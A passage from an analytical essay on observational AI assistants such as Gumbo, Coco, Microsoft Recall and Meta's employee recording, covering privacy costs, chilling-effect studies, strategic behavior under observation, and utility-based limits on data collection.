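The researchers call the system well calibrated, but giving every statement the same confidence of 0.76 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.18. In a later trial with screenshots, participants judged 79% of statements correct and the Brier score was 0.28. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would have scored better, at 0.25. The system's errors were mostly underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence, but its confidence scores in that trial were no more informative than a constant.

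A correct statement can also be of little use. For example, one correct statement was that a participant was aware of the risks of investing, which is true of most people who have read the disclaimer on an investment advertisement.

### Deciding when to interrupt

Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo on top of the user model. Whenever the model gains a new statement, Gumbo drafts five suggestions. For each one it estimates the probability P that the user would value it, the benefit B if so, the cost C₁ of an unwanted interruption, and the cost C₂ of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. It interrupts if

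P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

which is the same as P > C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂). Suppose a list of suit-rental shops is worth 6 to the user, an unwanted interruption costs 3 and a missed chance costs 1. Gumbo should then interrupt whenever P is above 0.3.

The rule is sensible, but a language model estimates all four numbers. Too many suggestions got through because the rule is applied to each one separately, while people mind the fifth interruption more than the first. So Shaikh and colleagues added a limit of one suggestion a minute.

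Five people used Gumbo for five days, and on the first day it only observed. All the participants were acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances. They rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were promising but failed in execution. For example, one participant received a message that Gumbo had scheduled reminders, which it had no way to do.

The best suggestions met needs that participants hadn't stated. One participant, who was moving across the country, received a plan that accounted for their budget, roommate and move-in date, even though half the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Another had been reading about a new theoretical framework and received an outline relating it to their own research, in the format they usually used for new ideas. But the trial didn't compare this assistant with one that asked users each morning what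 they were working on, so it can't show how many of these suggestions required the screenshots.

Some participants disliked being described. The statements participants marked as correct included that one was unhappy at work and that another was struggling to fix bugs. One participant found such statements judgmental, while another felt validated by a statement about stress. A third wanted to hide any statement about ability, even a true one, and would have preferred Gumbo to ask about their experience with PowerPoint instead of assuming it.

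Trust in the researchers also mattered. One participant said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Shaikh and colleagues recommend running user models on the user's own computer, but the models in their studies ran on servers the research team controlled. Two of the five participants wanted to keep using Gumbo afterwards and had begun to think of more data to give it.

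### A privacy filter that has to look first

The filter draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of its setting. For each new observation, a language model uses the stored statements to determine whether the user is disclosing something new, what kind of information it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether it should be passed on. If a professor types a bank password and the store holds a statement that he discusses money only with his wife, the filter should block the observation.

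The system infers its user's privacy preferences from behavior too, so it must read what is on the screen before it can infer whether the user would consider it private. In the email test, participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 statements as violations of their privacy. At that rate, a store of a thousand statements would contain about 39 that the user did not want there. One participant, who flagged two statements, was surprised to see friends' names. Another, who flagged three, said that one came from a phishing email, which the system had mistaken for evidence of the participant's own interests.

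In the Gumbo trial, the filter let through inferences about sensitive topics because a participant had looked at those topics and discussed them with other people. But telling a friend something is poor evidence that a person would be willing to tell a computer. The participant thought the filter should be stricter than their past behavior implied, and wanted to be able to inspect its decisions.

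### Learning when help is welcome

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, address the narrower problem of when to offer help. Their desktop assistant, Coco, has an observer that receives recent screenshots and the user's clicks and keystrokes. It writes a short summary of the activity, a guess at the user's immediate goal, a rationale, and a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer help.

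Coco stores the summaries in a long-term memory and uses Shaikh and colleagues' method to turn them into broader statements about the user. On the next round, the observer receives the latest summaries and the most relevant statements along with the new screenshots. When it offers help, a small pop-up appears, and a second agent does the work.

Coco counts a click on its pop-up as acceptance and a dismissed or expired pop-up as rejection. An assistant that learned only from these reactions might learn to stop offering help, since that would avoid rejection. Coco therefore also searches its records for signs that the user needed help it didn't offer, such as repeating the same operation or opening a chatbot. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are possible opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences. An expired pop-up is also ambiguous, because the user may have been on the phone.

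Coco then corrects its past decisions and learns from the corrections, either by revising a list of up to 50 written rules or by adjusting a small set of the model's weights. One of the researchers used it for a week and inspected the rules. By the second day, Coco had learned to offer help when "TODO" appeared in a document. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were only scrolling past one. By the seventh, it distinguished between writing missing text, which the researcher welcomed help with, and inserting material they had already checked.

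### The week-long study

Ten people used Coco for a week during their ordinary work. Shao and colleagues tracked its performance with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of Coco's offers that the user wanted. Recall is the share of moments needing help at which Coco offered it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

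TP is the number of wanted offers, FP the number of unwanted offers, and FN the number of needs that Coco missed. The score runs from 0 to 1, and both unwanted offers and missed needs can lower it.

The screenshots stayed on the participants' computers, so the researchers could not check what people had needed. They counted an offer as wanted if the participant gave it a thumbs-up, and as unwanted if the participant gave it a thumbs-down or dismissed it. They counted a direct request made while Coco was silent as a missed need. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week.

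This is only a proxy, mainly because people don't request all the help they could use. Suppose Harriet gives six thumbs-up, dismisses six offers and makes four requests. Her score is 12/22, or about 0.55. If there were 20 more moments when she would have welcomed help but didn't think to ask, her true score would be 12/42, or about 0.29. Shao and colleagues note that their method may undercount missed needs. It leaves out the needs users don't voice, which are the main reason for having an assistant watch.

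The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from people learning to use Coco. On the first day, six of the ten participants scored zero because Coco made no suggestion they found helpful. If 0.199 was that day's average, the other four already averaged about 0.50, close to where the whole group finished. Much of the rise would then have come from Coco starting to help the six who had scored zero.

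### What the benchmark compared

To test Coco without recording real people, Shao and colleagues took screen recordings of 108 long computer tasks and invented four users with different attitudes to help. A language model judged, moment by moment, whether each user would want an offer of help. The researchers kept only the judgments that the model repeated consistently, and people reviewed those in favor of offering help. The labels are still simulated, so a high score means agreement with a language model's judgments about invented users.

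The observer, using a 9-billion-parameter model, scored 0.186 before any personalization. An accurate written profile of the user raised the score to 0.393, and adaptation from feedback raised it to 0.483. The language model that produced the labels had used the same profile, so the profile left out nothing about the simulated person. The feedback came from more than 500 labeled moments per user and probably helped by showing how the labeling model applied the profile to particular screens.

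Results vary widely between users, which the average does not show. The last column below gives the score an assistant would get by offering help at every moment without looking at anything. It is calculated from the label counts and does not appear in the paper.

| Simulated user | Moments calling for help | Accurate profile | Adapted from feedback | Always offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants repetitive work automated | 100 of 239 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
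| Delegates whole sub-tasks | 192 of 237 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Wants to learn by doing | 10 of 285 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Wants occasional drafts | 30 of 239 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

An assistant that constantly offered everyone help would score higher on F1 than the accurate profile and close to the adapted observer, because F1 doesn't count correct decisions to stay quiet. Coco looks better on plain accuracy. The adapted observer was right at 78% of moments, while an assistant that never offered help would have been right at 65%, so the observer did learn something about timing. But its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%, and it did worse than the written profile for the user who wanted only occasional drafts and had said they disliked frequent notifications.

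When Shao and colleagues removed the accumulated context, the adapted observer's score fell from 0.483 to 0.388, about the same as with the accurate profile. With two other models the drop was smaller, from 0.433 to 0.398 and from 0.321 to 0.304. However, every version they tested, including the one without context, saw the current screen. The comparison therefore measures the value of retaining what the assistant has seen, not the value of watching. To measure that, they would need to compare Coco with an assistant that has a good profile and waits for a request. They would also need a profile written by a real user, since few people could describe themselves as exactly as the benchmark describes its invented users.

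Shao and colleagues say that personalized AI involves an "inherent tension" because an agent personalizes better when it can observe and retain more, but "broader observation increases exposure to sensitive information". Their results support the claim that retaining more improves personalization, strongly for one model and weakly for the others. They assume, but do not test, that observing more also improves it.

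To limit the exposure, the observer runs on the user's own machine. It takes about three seconds per observation on a high-end consumer graphics card, and the raw screenshots never leave the computer. But the agent that carries out the work currently relies on larger models in the cloud, so some of what Coco has stored about the user may leave the device when the user accepts help. How well local storage protects the user also depends on who else can get into the machine.

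### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft's Recall, the best-known product of this kind, records the screen so that users can find things they have seen before. Zee News' *Seriously?* reports that it takes a screenshot roughly every five seconds and covers most apps, webpages and documents. At that rate, eight hours of continuous use would produce about 5,760 images. Recall stores them on the computer, where local AI models make them searchable. By default, it reserves 150 gigabytes of a one-terabyte drive.

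The 2024 version of Microsoft's Recall kept its data in an unencrypted database that any app on the machine could extract, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. Microsoft withdrew Recall, rebuilt its security and released it in April 2025 for a class of newer Windows 11 computers. It is now off unless the user opts in during setup, and users can exclude particular apps and websites. The BL:UF also reports that a researcher who had broken into the original later got into the new version from an ordinary Windows login, and that Microsoft regards this as working as designed.

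Recall collects much the same material as Gumbo but uses it mainly for search. It could support a preference learner without recording anything more. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* describes a more limited alternative, Context Vault, which Microsoft is also testing. Users add items to it by hand, so they choose what it contains, much as they choose what to reveal when they answer a question.

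### Mail, glasses and pendants

An assistant that reads mail and files uses messages and documents that already exist, often on the servers of the company that provides the assistant, so it doesn't need new recordings. It adds inferences drawn from this material, and the email test shows how much a system can infer from 200 messages, including things about the user's friends.

Recording wearables capture events that would otherwise leave no record. Camera glasses typically take photographs or video when the wearer presses a button or gives a command, while some pendants record and transcribe conversation throughout the day. Gumbo's participants pointed out that it missed everything away from the computer, and pendants come closer to the continuous observation they had in mind. Pendants also record everyone the wearer talks to, who may have rights over the recordings.

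### Recording employees to train agents

In April 2026, Meta began recording its US employees' computer activity to train AI agents. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* describes a tool, the Model Capability Initiative, that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted examples of small actions that its models handled poorly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. It said it would not use the data to evaluate employees' performance.

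The tool monitored more than that purpose suggests. *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history*, by Jacobs, summarizes internal documents reviewed by Reuters, which show that the tool covered more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and chats that colleagues abroad sent to American staff, although Meta had not installed it on their computers. Some employees concluded that it logged browsing history and clipboard actions as well. Meta called their claims "fundamentally inaccurate" without addressing the technical details.

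The tool was on by default, and at first employees could not opt out. When one employee worried that the data might leak, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that it was "tightly controlled", according to Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’*. Employees feared that the screenshots would include passwords, immigration forms and credit card details, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the program. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that by early June Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption.

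Later that month, an engineer found that people across the company could see the collected data, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the program off within hours. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the pause on June 22.

Meta was collecting demonstrations of how people use software, not trying to learn what any particular employee wanted. According to Geo News' *Meta deploys surveillance software to track employees' screen activity*, Bosworth had written that the resulting agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. An assistance game assumes that the person being observed benefits when the machine learns. Meta's employees had reason to doubt that they would benefit, because the company was preparing to lay off about a tenth of its workforce at the time.

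NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that a manager said in July that the data had not gone into Meta's latest models, while Bosworth said it had been more useful than the company expected. Meta has not explained how it used the data. It says the program is suspended and that participation would be optional if the program returned.

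## How people act when they know they are being watched

A record of what someone does is good evidence of what they want only if they would have acted the same way without being recorded. A Meta employee who knew that a tool was capturing her screen had a reason to wait until she was home to check her bank balance. If she did, a model trained on the recording would underestimate how often she checks it.

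The assistant calculates P(behavior | θ) from what each action is worth to the person. If she also cares how the action will look, the calculation leaves out one of her motives. More recordings don't fix this, because the same motive affects all of them. Economists call a choice privacy-aware if the person makes it partly because of what it will reveal to an observer.

### Ranking what a choice reveals

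Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, worked out how much an observer can learn from the choices of someone who cares about privacy. In their example, Alice picks political blogs to read while an observer such as Google or the US National Security Agency watches. She likes blog *a* best but may read blog *b* instead because she doesn't want the observer to know her politics.

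In the textbook theory of choice, a person ranks the objects on offer and takes the highest. An observer who sees her take a from a menu of a, b and c can note down that she prefers a to b and a to c. Cummings and colleagues keep this observer but change the person. Alice ranks pairs (x, B), where x is the object she gets and B is the set of comparisons the observer notes down when she takes it. With three blogs on the menu, she compares:

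- blog a, with the observer believing that she prefers a to b and to c
- blog b, with the observer believing that she prefers b to a and to c
- blog c, with the observer believing that she prefers c to a and to b.

She takes whichever pair she ranks highest. In symbols, if she picks x from a menu A, then for every other option y on the menu

(x, {(x, z) : z in A, z ≠ x}) ≻ (y, {(y, z) : z in A, z ≠ y})

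where (x, z) stands for the inference that she prefers x to z.

If Alice could rank these pairs in any way, it would be unsurprising that an observer learned nothing. So Cummings and colleagues add two conditions that normally restrict behavior a good deal. The first is monotonicity, which means that for any given object she prefers to reveal less. If B is only part of B′, she ranks (x, B) above (x, B′). The second is separability, which means that if she prefers a to b when both would reveal the same thing, she prefers a to b whatever that thing is. Separability gives her a true ranking of the objects themselves, which the observer wants to discover.

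When people know they are being watched, an observer can't tell from their choices how they rank the objects. Cummings and colleagues prove that for any ranking of the objects and any record of choices, with one choice from each menu, some monotone and separable preference has that ranking and produces those choices. If Alice reads blog a every time it is on offer, she may like it best or like it least. Designing the menus doesn't help the observer, so the carefully chosen tests that worked well for Amin and colleagues' learner would fail here.

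### Why Alice always has an alibi

If Alice picks a from a menu of a and b, she reveals that she prefers a to b, and if she picks b, she reveals the opposite. Neither choice reveals everything the other does, so monotonicity doesn't determine which revelation she minds more. Separability compares a with b only when both reveal the same thing, which never happens on a real menu. She could therefore have made either choice because she minded what the alternative would reveal, an explanation Cummings and colleagues call her "alibi".

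The explanations for choices from different menus must also be consistent with one another. To show that they are, the proof draws an arrow from each pair, made up of an object and what choosing it reveals, to every pair that must rank below it because of monotonicity, separability or an observed choice. If the arrows never form a loop, a standard lemma extends them to a complete ranking. Monotonicity arrows can't be part of a loop because they lead to larger revelations and no arrow leads back to a smaller one. Separability arrows change the object but keep the revelation. For example, one might lead from "a, known to prefer a to b" to "b, known to prefer a to b". No menu offers the second pair, so no observed choice leads on from it and the path never returns to its start.

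In the textbook theory, some patterns of choice are inconsistent, such as choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a. Alice's wish for privacy could explain each of these choices, but she might worry that the observer would infer from such an odd pattern that she has something to hide. Cummings and colleagues therefore extend the model to people who care what their choices reveal about their wish for privacy, and to people who reason any number of steps further, and show that the theorem still holds.

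Armstrong and Mindermann had to allow for people who are bad at getting what they want, but here the observer learns nothing about Alice's preference ranking even though she is perfectly rational.

### Putting a price on each revelation

To get further, Cummings and colleagues suggest an additive model. Alice gains u(x) from the object she takes and loses v(x, y) for each option y she passes over, because the observer learns that she prefers x to y. She picks the x with the highest value of

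u(x) − Σ v(x, y)

where the sum runs over the other options on the menu.

Suppose a reader values blog a at 5 and blog b at 3. She loses 4 if an observer concludes that she prefers a, and 1 if he concludes that she prefers b. She reads a when no one is watching. When she is observed, she would get 5 − 4 = 1 from a and 3 − 1 = 2 from b, so she reads b, as someone who prefers b would.

Unlike the general model, the additive one rules out some behavior. Suppose Alice picks a from a menu of a and b, but switches to b when d is added. Under the additive model, she must mind revealing that she prefers a to d more than revealing that she prefers b to d. Suppose adding d also moves her from b to c when the menu is b and c, and from c to a when the menu is c and a. Then she must mind revealing a preference for a over d more than one for b over d, b over d more than c over d, and c over d more than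 a over d, which is impossible. An observer who saw all six choices could conclude that the additive model doesn't describe her.

Testing a model is easier than using it to learn someone's tastes. Cummings and colleagues say that an observer could estimate u and v from choices, but choices alone don't determine how Alice ranks the blogs, even in this model. Suppose a is worth 2 to her instead of 5, and revealing that she prefers any other blog to a lowers her utility by 3 more than before. Every option on a menu that includes a then loses the same 3, and menus without a are unaffected, so she makes the same choices as before. This Alice truly prefers b to a, but an observer couldn't distinguish her from the original Alice by her choices.

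The observer needs a further assumption about how much Alice loses by revealing her preferences. He might assume that the loss depends only on which blog she seems to like, so that she loses 4 for each blog she ranks below a and 1 for each blog she ranks below b. If her choices are noisy, he can also measure how strongly she leans toward each blog by how often she picks it. On a menu of two, b leads a by 1. With a third blog on the menu, a falls to 5 − 8 = −3 and b to 3 − 2 = 1, so b leads by 4. Each extra blog sets a back by 3 relative to b. He can extrapolate back to a choice that reveals nothing, where a would lead by 2, which is the true difference. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of his assumption about her losses.

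### What an observer can still learn

The theorem concerns which explanations are possible, not which are likely, so an observer who knows roughly how many people hide their tastes can still learn from their choices. Suppose half of all readers prefer a, and one in ten of those hides it by reading b. Then only about 9% of the people seen reading b prefer a. If six in ten hide it, the figure is 37.5%. In both cases, anyone seen reading a almost certainly likes it, because nobody has a reason to pretend to. When people choose with privacy in mind, their unembarrassing choices therefore become the least reliable evidence of what they prefer.

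The observer can't tell from the record alone how many people hide their behavior, so he has to estimate that number another way. He might compare people who know he is watching with people who don't.

Monotonicity also excludes people who want others to know their tastes, such as someone who buys a difficult book to display behind her desk. Cummings and colleagues point out that the additive model counts a privacy loss again each time Alice reveals the same preference. In practice, once she thinks the observer knows her politics, she may see little point in hiding them.

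### The incentive to watch in secret

The theorem requires Alice to know about the observer. If she doesn't, she reads a and the observer learns her true preference. Cummings and colleagues give this as one reason, along with politics and public image, why Google and the NSA seem to dislike discussing what they monitor.

Even a well-meaning observer has an incentive to go unnoticed. An assistant designed purely to help Alice would estimate her tastes more accurately if she forgot it was there. If its designers judge it only by the accuracy of its estimates, they will favor inconspicuous cameras and notices that people click past without reading.

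Secret observation produces better evidence only while it stays secret. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked about the agency's surveillance of the internet. Many people learned at about the same time that someone might be recording what they read and searched for, so researchers could compare how people behaved before and after.

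### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In law, a chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for one among readers of English Wikipedia. He selected 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". He added up the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled 81 million.

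Average monthly views were about 19% lower after June 2013 than before, but a general decline in Wikipedia's readership could also have lowered them. Penney therefore fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, controlling for total Wikipedia traffic, and measured the gap between the lines at the time of the disclosures. The gap was 853,586 views, almost 30% of the total for May 2013.

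The page on Hamas distorted these trend lines because its views rose during the fighting in Gaza, from about 72,000 in a typical month to 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. With that page excluded, the immediate fall was just under 20%, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 30,000 views a month to a loss of about 33,000.

Penney then compared the 31 articles that survey participants had rated most sensitive with 25 articles about security agencies. He expected the agency articles to attract similar readers without making them nervous. Views of the sensitive articles immediately fell by more than a quarter, while views of the agency articles hardly changed.

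Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, later restated the finding as evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, disputed it on behalf of the US Department of Justice. Each man was writing for one side of the case, but several of Salzberg's objections are good.

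The most damaging objection to Penney's study concerns timing. Views of the 48 Wikipedia articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. Penney's method allows for a single break, in June, so it can count part of the decline after the bombing as an effect of the disclosures. The model also does not adjust for the seasons, although a Wikimedia witness said traffic dips in summer, when students are away.

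Salzberg also objects that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones, a limitation that The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) had already noted. According to Salzberg, mobile devices accounted for about 12% of Wikipedia views at the start of the study and 32% at the end. If readers of these articles switched at the same steady pace, the switch alone would have removed somewhat under 20,000 desktop views a month, more than half of the later decline. But a steady switch wouldn't cause a sudden fall in June, and it should have reduced views of the agency articles too.

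After adjusting for phone traffic and extending the data to 2018, Salzberg found that average views of the terrorism-related Wikipedia articles in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level. Some immediate fall after the NSA surveillance revelations of June 2013 is still plausible, because views of articles about security agencies didn't fall in the same way. The size of that fall is uncertain because of the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The evidence for a lasting effect is weak.

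Self-reports also suggest a modest effect. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He takes the average of 2.62 as a sign of avoidance, but it is below the midpoint of the scale. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, reports a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed that the government monitored Muslims' internet use, yet 89.1% said they hadn't changed their behavior. However, people worried about surveillance may also be careful about what they say in a survey.

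Page view counts don't show which readers changed their behavior. A 20% fall could mean that every reader looked up a fifth fewer of these articles or that a fifth of readers stopped looking them up altogether. The difference matters for preference learning because a system that interprets one person's record can't correct it with an average across readers.

### Google searches

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier tested the same idea on Google searches. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, they tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries, using independent ratings of how sensitive each term was. After June 2013, people in these countries searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

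Priceonomics explains that the raters also scored how embarrassing terms would be in front of a friend. That let the researchers separate fear of the government from ordinary embarrassment. The terms they tracked included "anthrax", "pipe bomb" and "LARP" (live action role-play).

Accounts of the effect's size differ. Priceonomics puts the fall at roughly 10% and The Signpost at 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the effect as small and called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". It also described the effect as found only in the US, though the paper's abstract reports it across countries. Salzberg points out that in the 2017 version of the paper, the effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes additional variables.

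Being watched by a private company may have a similar effect. In March 2012, Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services. For a month or two, searches on sensitive topics fell by 3 to 7% relative to ordinary ones, and health searches seem to have fallen most. A fall of that size would hardly affect Google's estimate of what the public wants to know, but if someone stops searching for her symptoms, her search record will lack the information a helpful assistant would most need.

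### Hand washing with an auditor in sight

Seeing an observer in the corridor is very different from reading about a surveillance program. Hospitals send auditors to check whether staff clean their hands, and have long suspected that staff do so more often when an auditor is there. Psychologists call this kind of change the Hawthorne effect.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system* (Srigley et al., 2014) measured how hospital staff's hand hygiene changed when auditors were present. For eight months, sensors in two units of a hospital recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked where the auditors were. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. The visible dispensers had averaged 1.07 uses an hour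 in the previous week.

In the few minutes before the auditors arrived, the rate was 1.50, so most of the rise came after staff could see them. It probably wasn't mainly because the auditors arrived at busy times. Inside patients' rooms, where the auditors generally couldn't see, the rate didn't change significantly.

This effect is far larger than any reported for Wikipedia or Google, probably because the auditor was visible, was judging the staff, and was looking for one easy action. The study counted how often staff used the dispensers but not how often they should have cleaned their hands, so it can't give the true compliance rate. But a learner that relied on the auditors' records would greatly overestimate how often the staff clean their hands.

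The study also shows why observers might want to watch unobtrusively. The sensors recorded staff all the time, but staff still cleaned their hands less when no auditor was in sight. A hospital that wants accurate figures has good reason to use sensors instead of auditors, although its staff would then clean their hands less often.

### Steering a recommender

People also change their behavior to influence what a machine does next, even when they don't mind what it learns about them. Someone who watches one video about a plane crash out of curiosity may get unwanted recommendations for similar videos for a month. If she expects this, she may skip the video even though she would enjoy it.

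In *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations. They also modeled this behavior as a game in which a system observes what users consume, estimates what they like, and recommends more of it. Users know this, so they exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes. Someone with a minority taste may avoid popular content she also likes, because the system might classify her as a mainstream user and stop recommending the less popular content she likes. The system then underestimates how much the two groups have in common.

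Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested people's behavior with a music player they had built. They told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Nearly half the participants said they also behaved strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked so that the platform wouldn't recommend too much of it.

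The music experiment has an advantage over the Snowden studies because the researchers controlled what people believed about the observer. But it was a laboratory task, and participants had been told what the algorithm tracked, so they may have thought about it more than they would at home. Still, the experiment shows that the same click can mean different things depending on what the person thinks the algorithm will do with it. If users learn that a platform has changed its algorithm, the platform's old data may no longer predict their behavior well.

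These users want the machine to act well but expect it to misread them, so they change their behavior to compensate. They aren't hiding, as Alice is, but they aren't simply revealing their tastes either. If a listener could tell the music player that she likes a song but doesn't want ten more like it, she would have less reason to skip it.

### When people have reason to teach

In the assistance game, the person also behaves differently because a machine is watching, and both of them benefit. For example, Harriet made a staple to guide the robot, and a robot that knew she was teaching could interpret her choice correctly.

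The same robot would badly misread Alice if it took her choice of blog b for a deliberate lesson, because it would treat b as something she especially wanted it to notice. A learner therefore needs to know whether a person is teaching it, hiding from it or ignoring it, and the theorem of Cummings and colleagues implies that it may not be able to work this out from the person's choices alone.

Alice's incentives are a better guide to whether she will reveal her true taste. Suppose her observer is an assistant that will recommend n more blogs of the kind she picks, and that being known to prefer that kind harms her only once. If she picks a, she gets 5 − 4 + 5n. If she picks b, she gets 3 − 1 + 3n. Even one recommendation is enough to make picking a, her true preference, better for her. Now suppose her employer can see what the assistant learns, and that this raises the harm of being known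 to prefer a from 4 to 40. She would then need at least 19 recommendations to do better by picking a.

Sharing an assistant with others can make a person less honest about what she wants, even if she has nothing to hide. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that learns from several people and then acts for all of them in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Each person wants the robot to serve her own preferences, but it serves some combination of everyone's, so each has a reason to misrepresent hers.

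Suppose Harriet likes the house at 22 degrees and her husband likes it at 18. A smart thermostat records the temperature each of them chooses during one evening alone, then keeps the house at the average of the two. If both are honest, it settles on 20. Harriet can pull it toward 22 by choosing a higher temperature on her own evening, but then she spends that evening too warm. If her discomfort grows with the square of the difference from 22 and the thermostat will run for four more evenings, her best choice is 24. If it will run for twelve, her best choice is 25. If her husband does the same in the other direction, they both spend an uncomfortable evening and the thermostat still settles on 20.

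Fickinger and colleagues prove that designers can't generally remove this incentive with a cleverer rule. They adapt a classic theorem about voting to the case where people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards. Under any deterministic rule that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do, either one person decides what the robot does or the robot has only two possible courses of action.

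In another simulation, two people showed a robot how to move around a small grid. The second person did best by demonstrating her true preferences when their goals were similar, but did better with a misleading demonstration when their goals conflicted.

The discomfort of a hot evening limits how much Harriet exaggerates. Fickinger and colleagues use the same effect in a version of their game where each person gets an immediate reward from the option she demonstrates, so pretending to like a bad option leaves her with a smaller reward. They show that this reduces the share of situations in which people benefit from misrepresenting their preferences. By the same logic, a learner should trust choices that have real consequences for the person more than clicks that have none.

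A person has most reason to teach a machine if it will use what it learns to benefit her, nobody she fears can see what it learns, and she isn't competing with others for its help. Her beliefs about these conditions determine how she behaves, even if they are wrong. The Gumbo participant who trusted the researcher had reason to cooperate, and Meta's employees had far less. If some employees kept their private business off their work computers, Meta's recordings wouldn't show how many.

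## Counting the wish for privacy as one preference among others

Russell's three principles suggest a simple reply to people who object to being watched. Their objection expresses a privacy preference, which is a preference about what others observe or infer about them. A machine whose only objective is to satisfy preferences will count this one along with the rest, and so will watch less.

The seat example has so far assumed that Harriet doesn't mind being observed. Suppose instead that each booking the assistant records lowers her payoff by 0.02, on the scale where the right seat is worth 1. One recorded booking leaves her with 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, three with 0.836, five with 0.842 and seven with 0.827, so the assistant should stop at five. If each recorded booking lowers her payoff by 0.35, the first leaves her with 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.50 she gets from a guess,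 so the assistant should record none. If the assistant can ask her, and the bother of being asked lowers her payoff by 0.05, she gets 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, which is better than recording any number of bookings in either case.

### Usefulness minus weighted sensitivity

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, turned this kind of weighing into a general method. A service could learn various facts about a user, such as her age group or whether she is at work. The method picks the set of facts, A, that maximizes

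F(A) = U(A) − λ × C(A)

U(A) is how much the facts improve the service, C(A) is how much privacy the user gives up, and λ converts one into the other. A larger λ means privacy counts for more and the service collects less.

Their example is web search, where the service tries to predict which page somebody wants from a short query. U(A) is the average number of bits by which the facts reduce uncertainty about that page. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely pages.) C(A) is the sum of two costs. Sensitivity adds up how much people mind revealing each fact. Identifiability is the chance that someone who knew the facts could guess who the user is:

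I(A) = Σ P(a) × max P(user | a)

The sum runs over the values, a, that the facts might take.

Each additional fact about a person is less useful because it overlaps with facts already collected. A search engine that already has a person's city gains less from her zip code than it would from the zip code alone. This pattern is called submodularity, and it is guaranteed if the facts are independent of one another given the page she wants.

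Identifiability does the opposite. Suppose eight people use a service and three yes-or-no facts together single out each of them. A snoop who knows none of the facts guesses right one time in eight. With one fact he is right one time in four, with two facts one time in two, and with three every time. The three facts add 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 to his chance of being right. Krause and Horvitz prove that a fact learned later always adds at least as much as it would have added earlier, if the facts are independent and together identify the person.

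The seat example assumed the same loss of privacy for every recorded booking. If Harriet's loss is instead 0.02 for the first booking, 0.04 for the second, 0.06 for the third and so on, her net benefit is 0.78 from one booking, 0.776 from three and 0.642 from five. The best number of bookings to record falls from five to one.

The guarantee about usefulness applies to information measured in bits, and payoffs can be less smooth. A second booking adds nothing to Harriet's payoff, but a third adds 0.096. With a flat penalty of 0.02 per booking, an assistant that judged bookings one at a time would stop after the first and miss the gain from recording five.

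### The search logs and the survey

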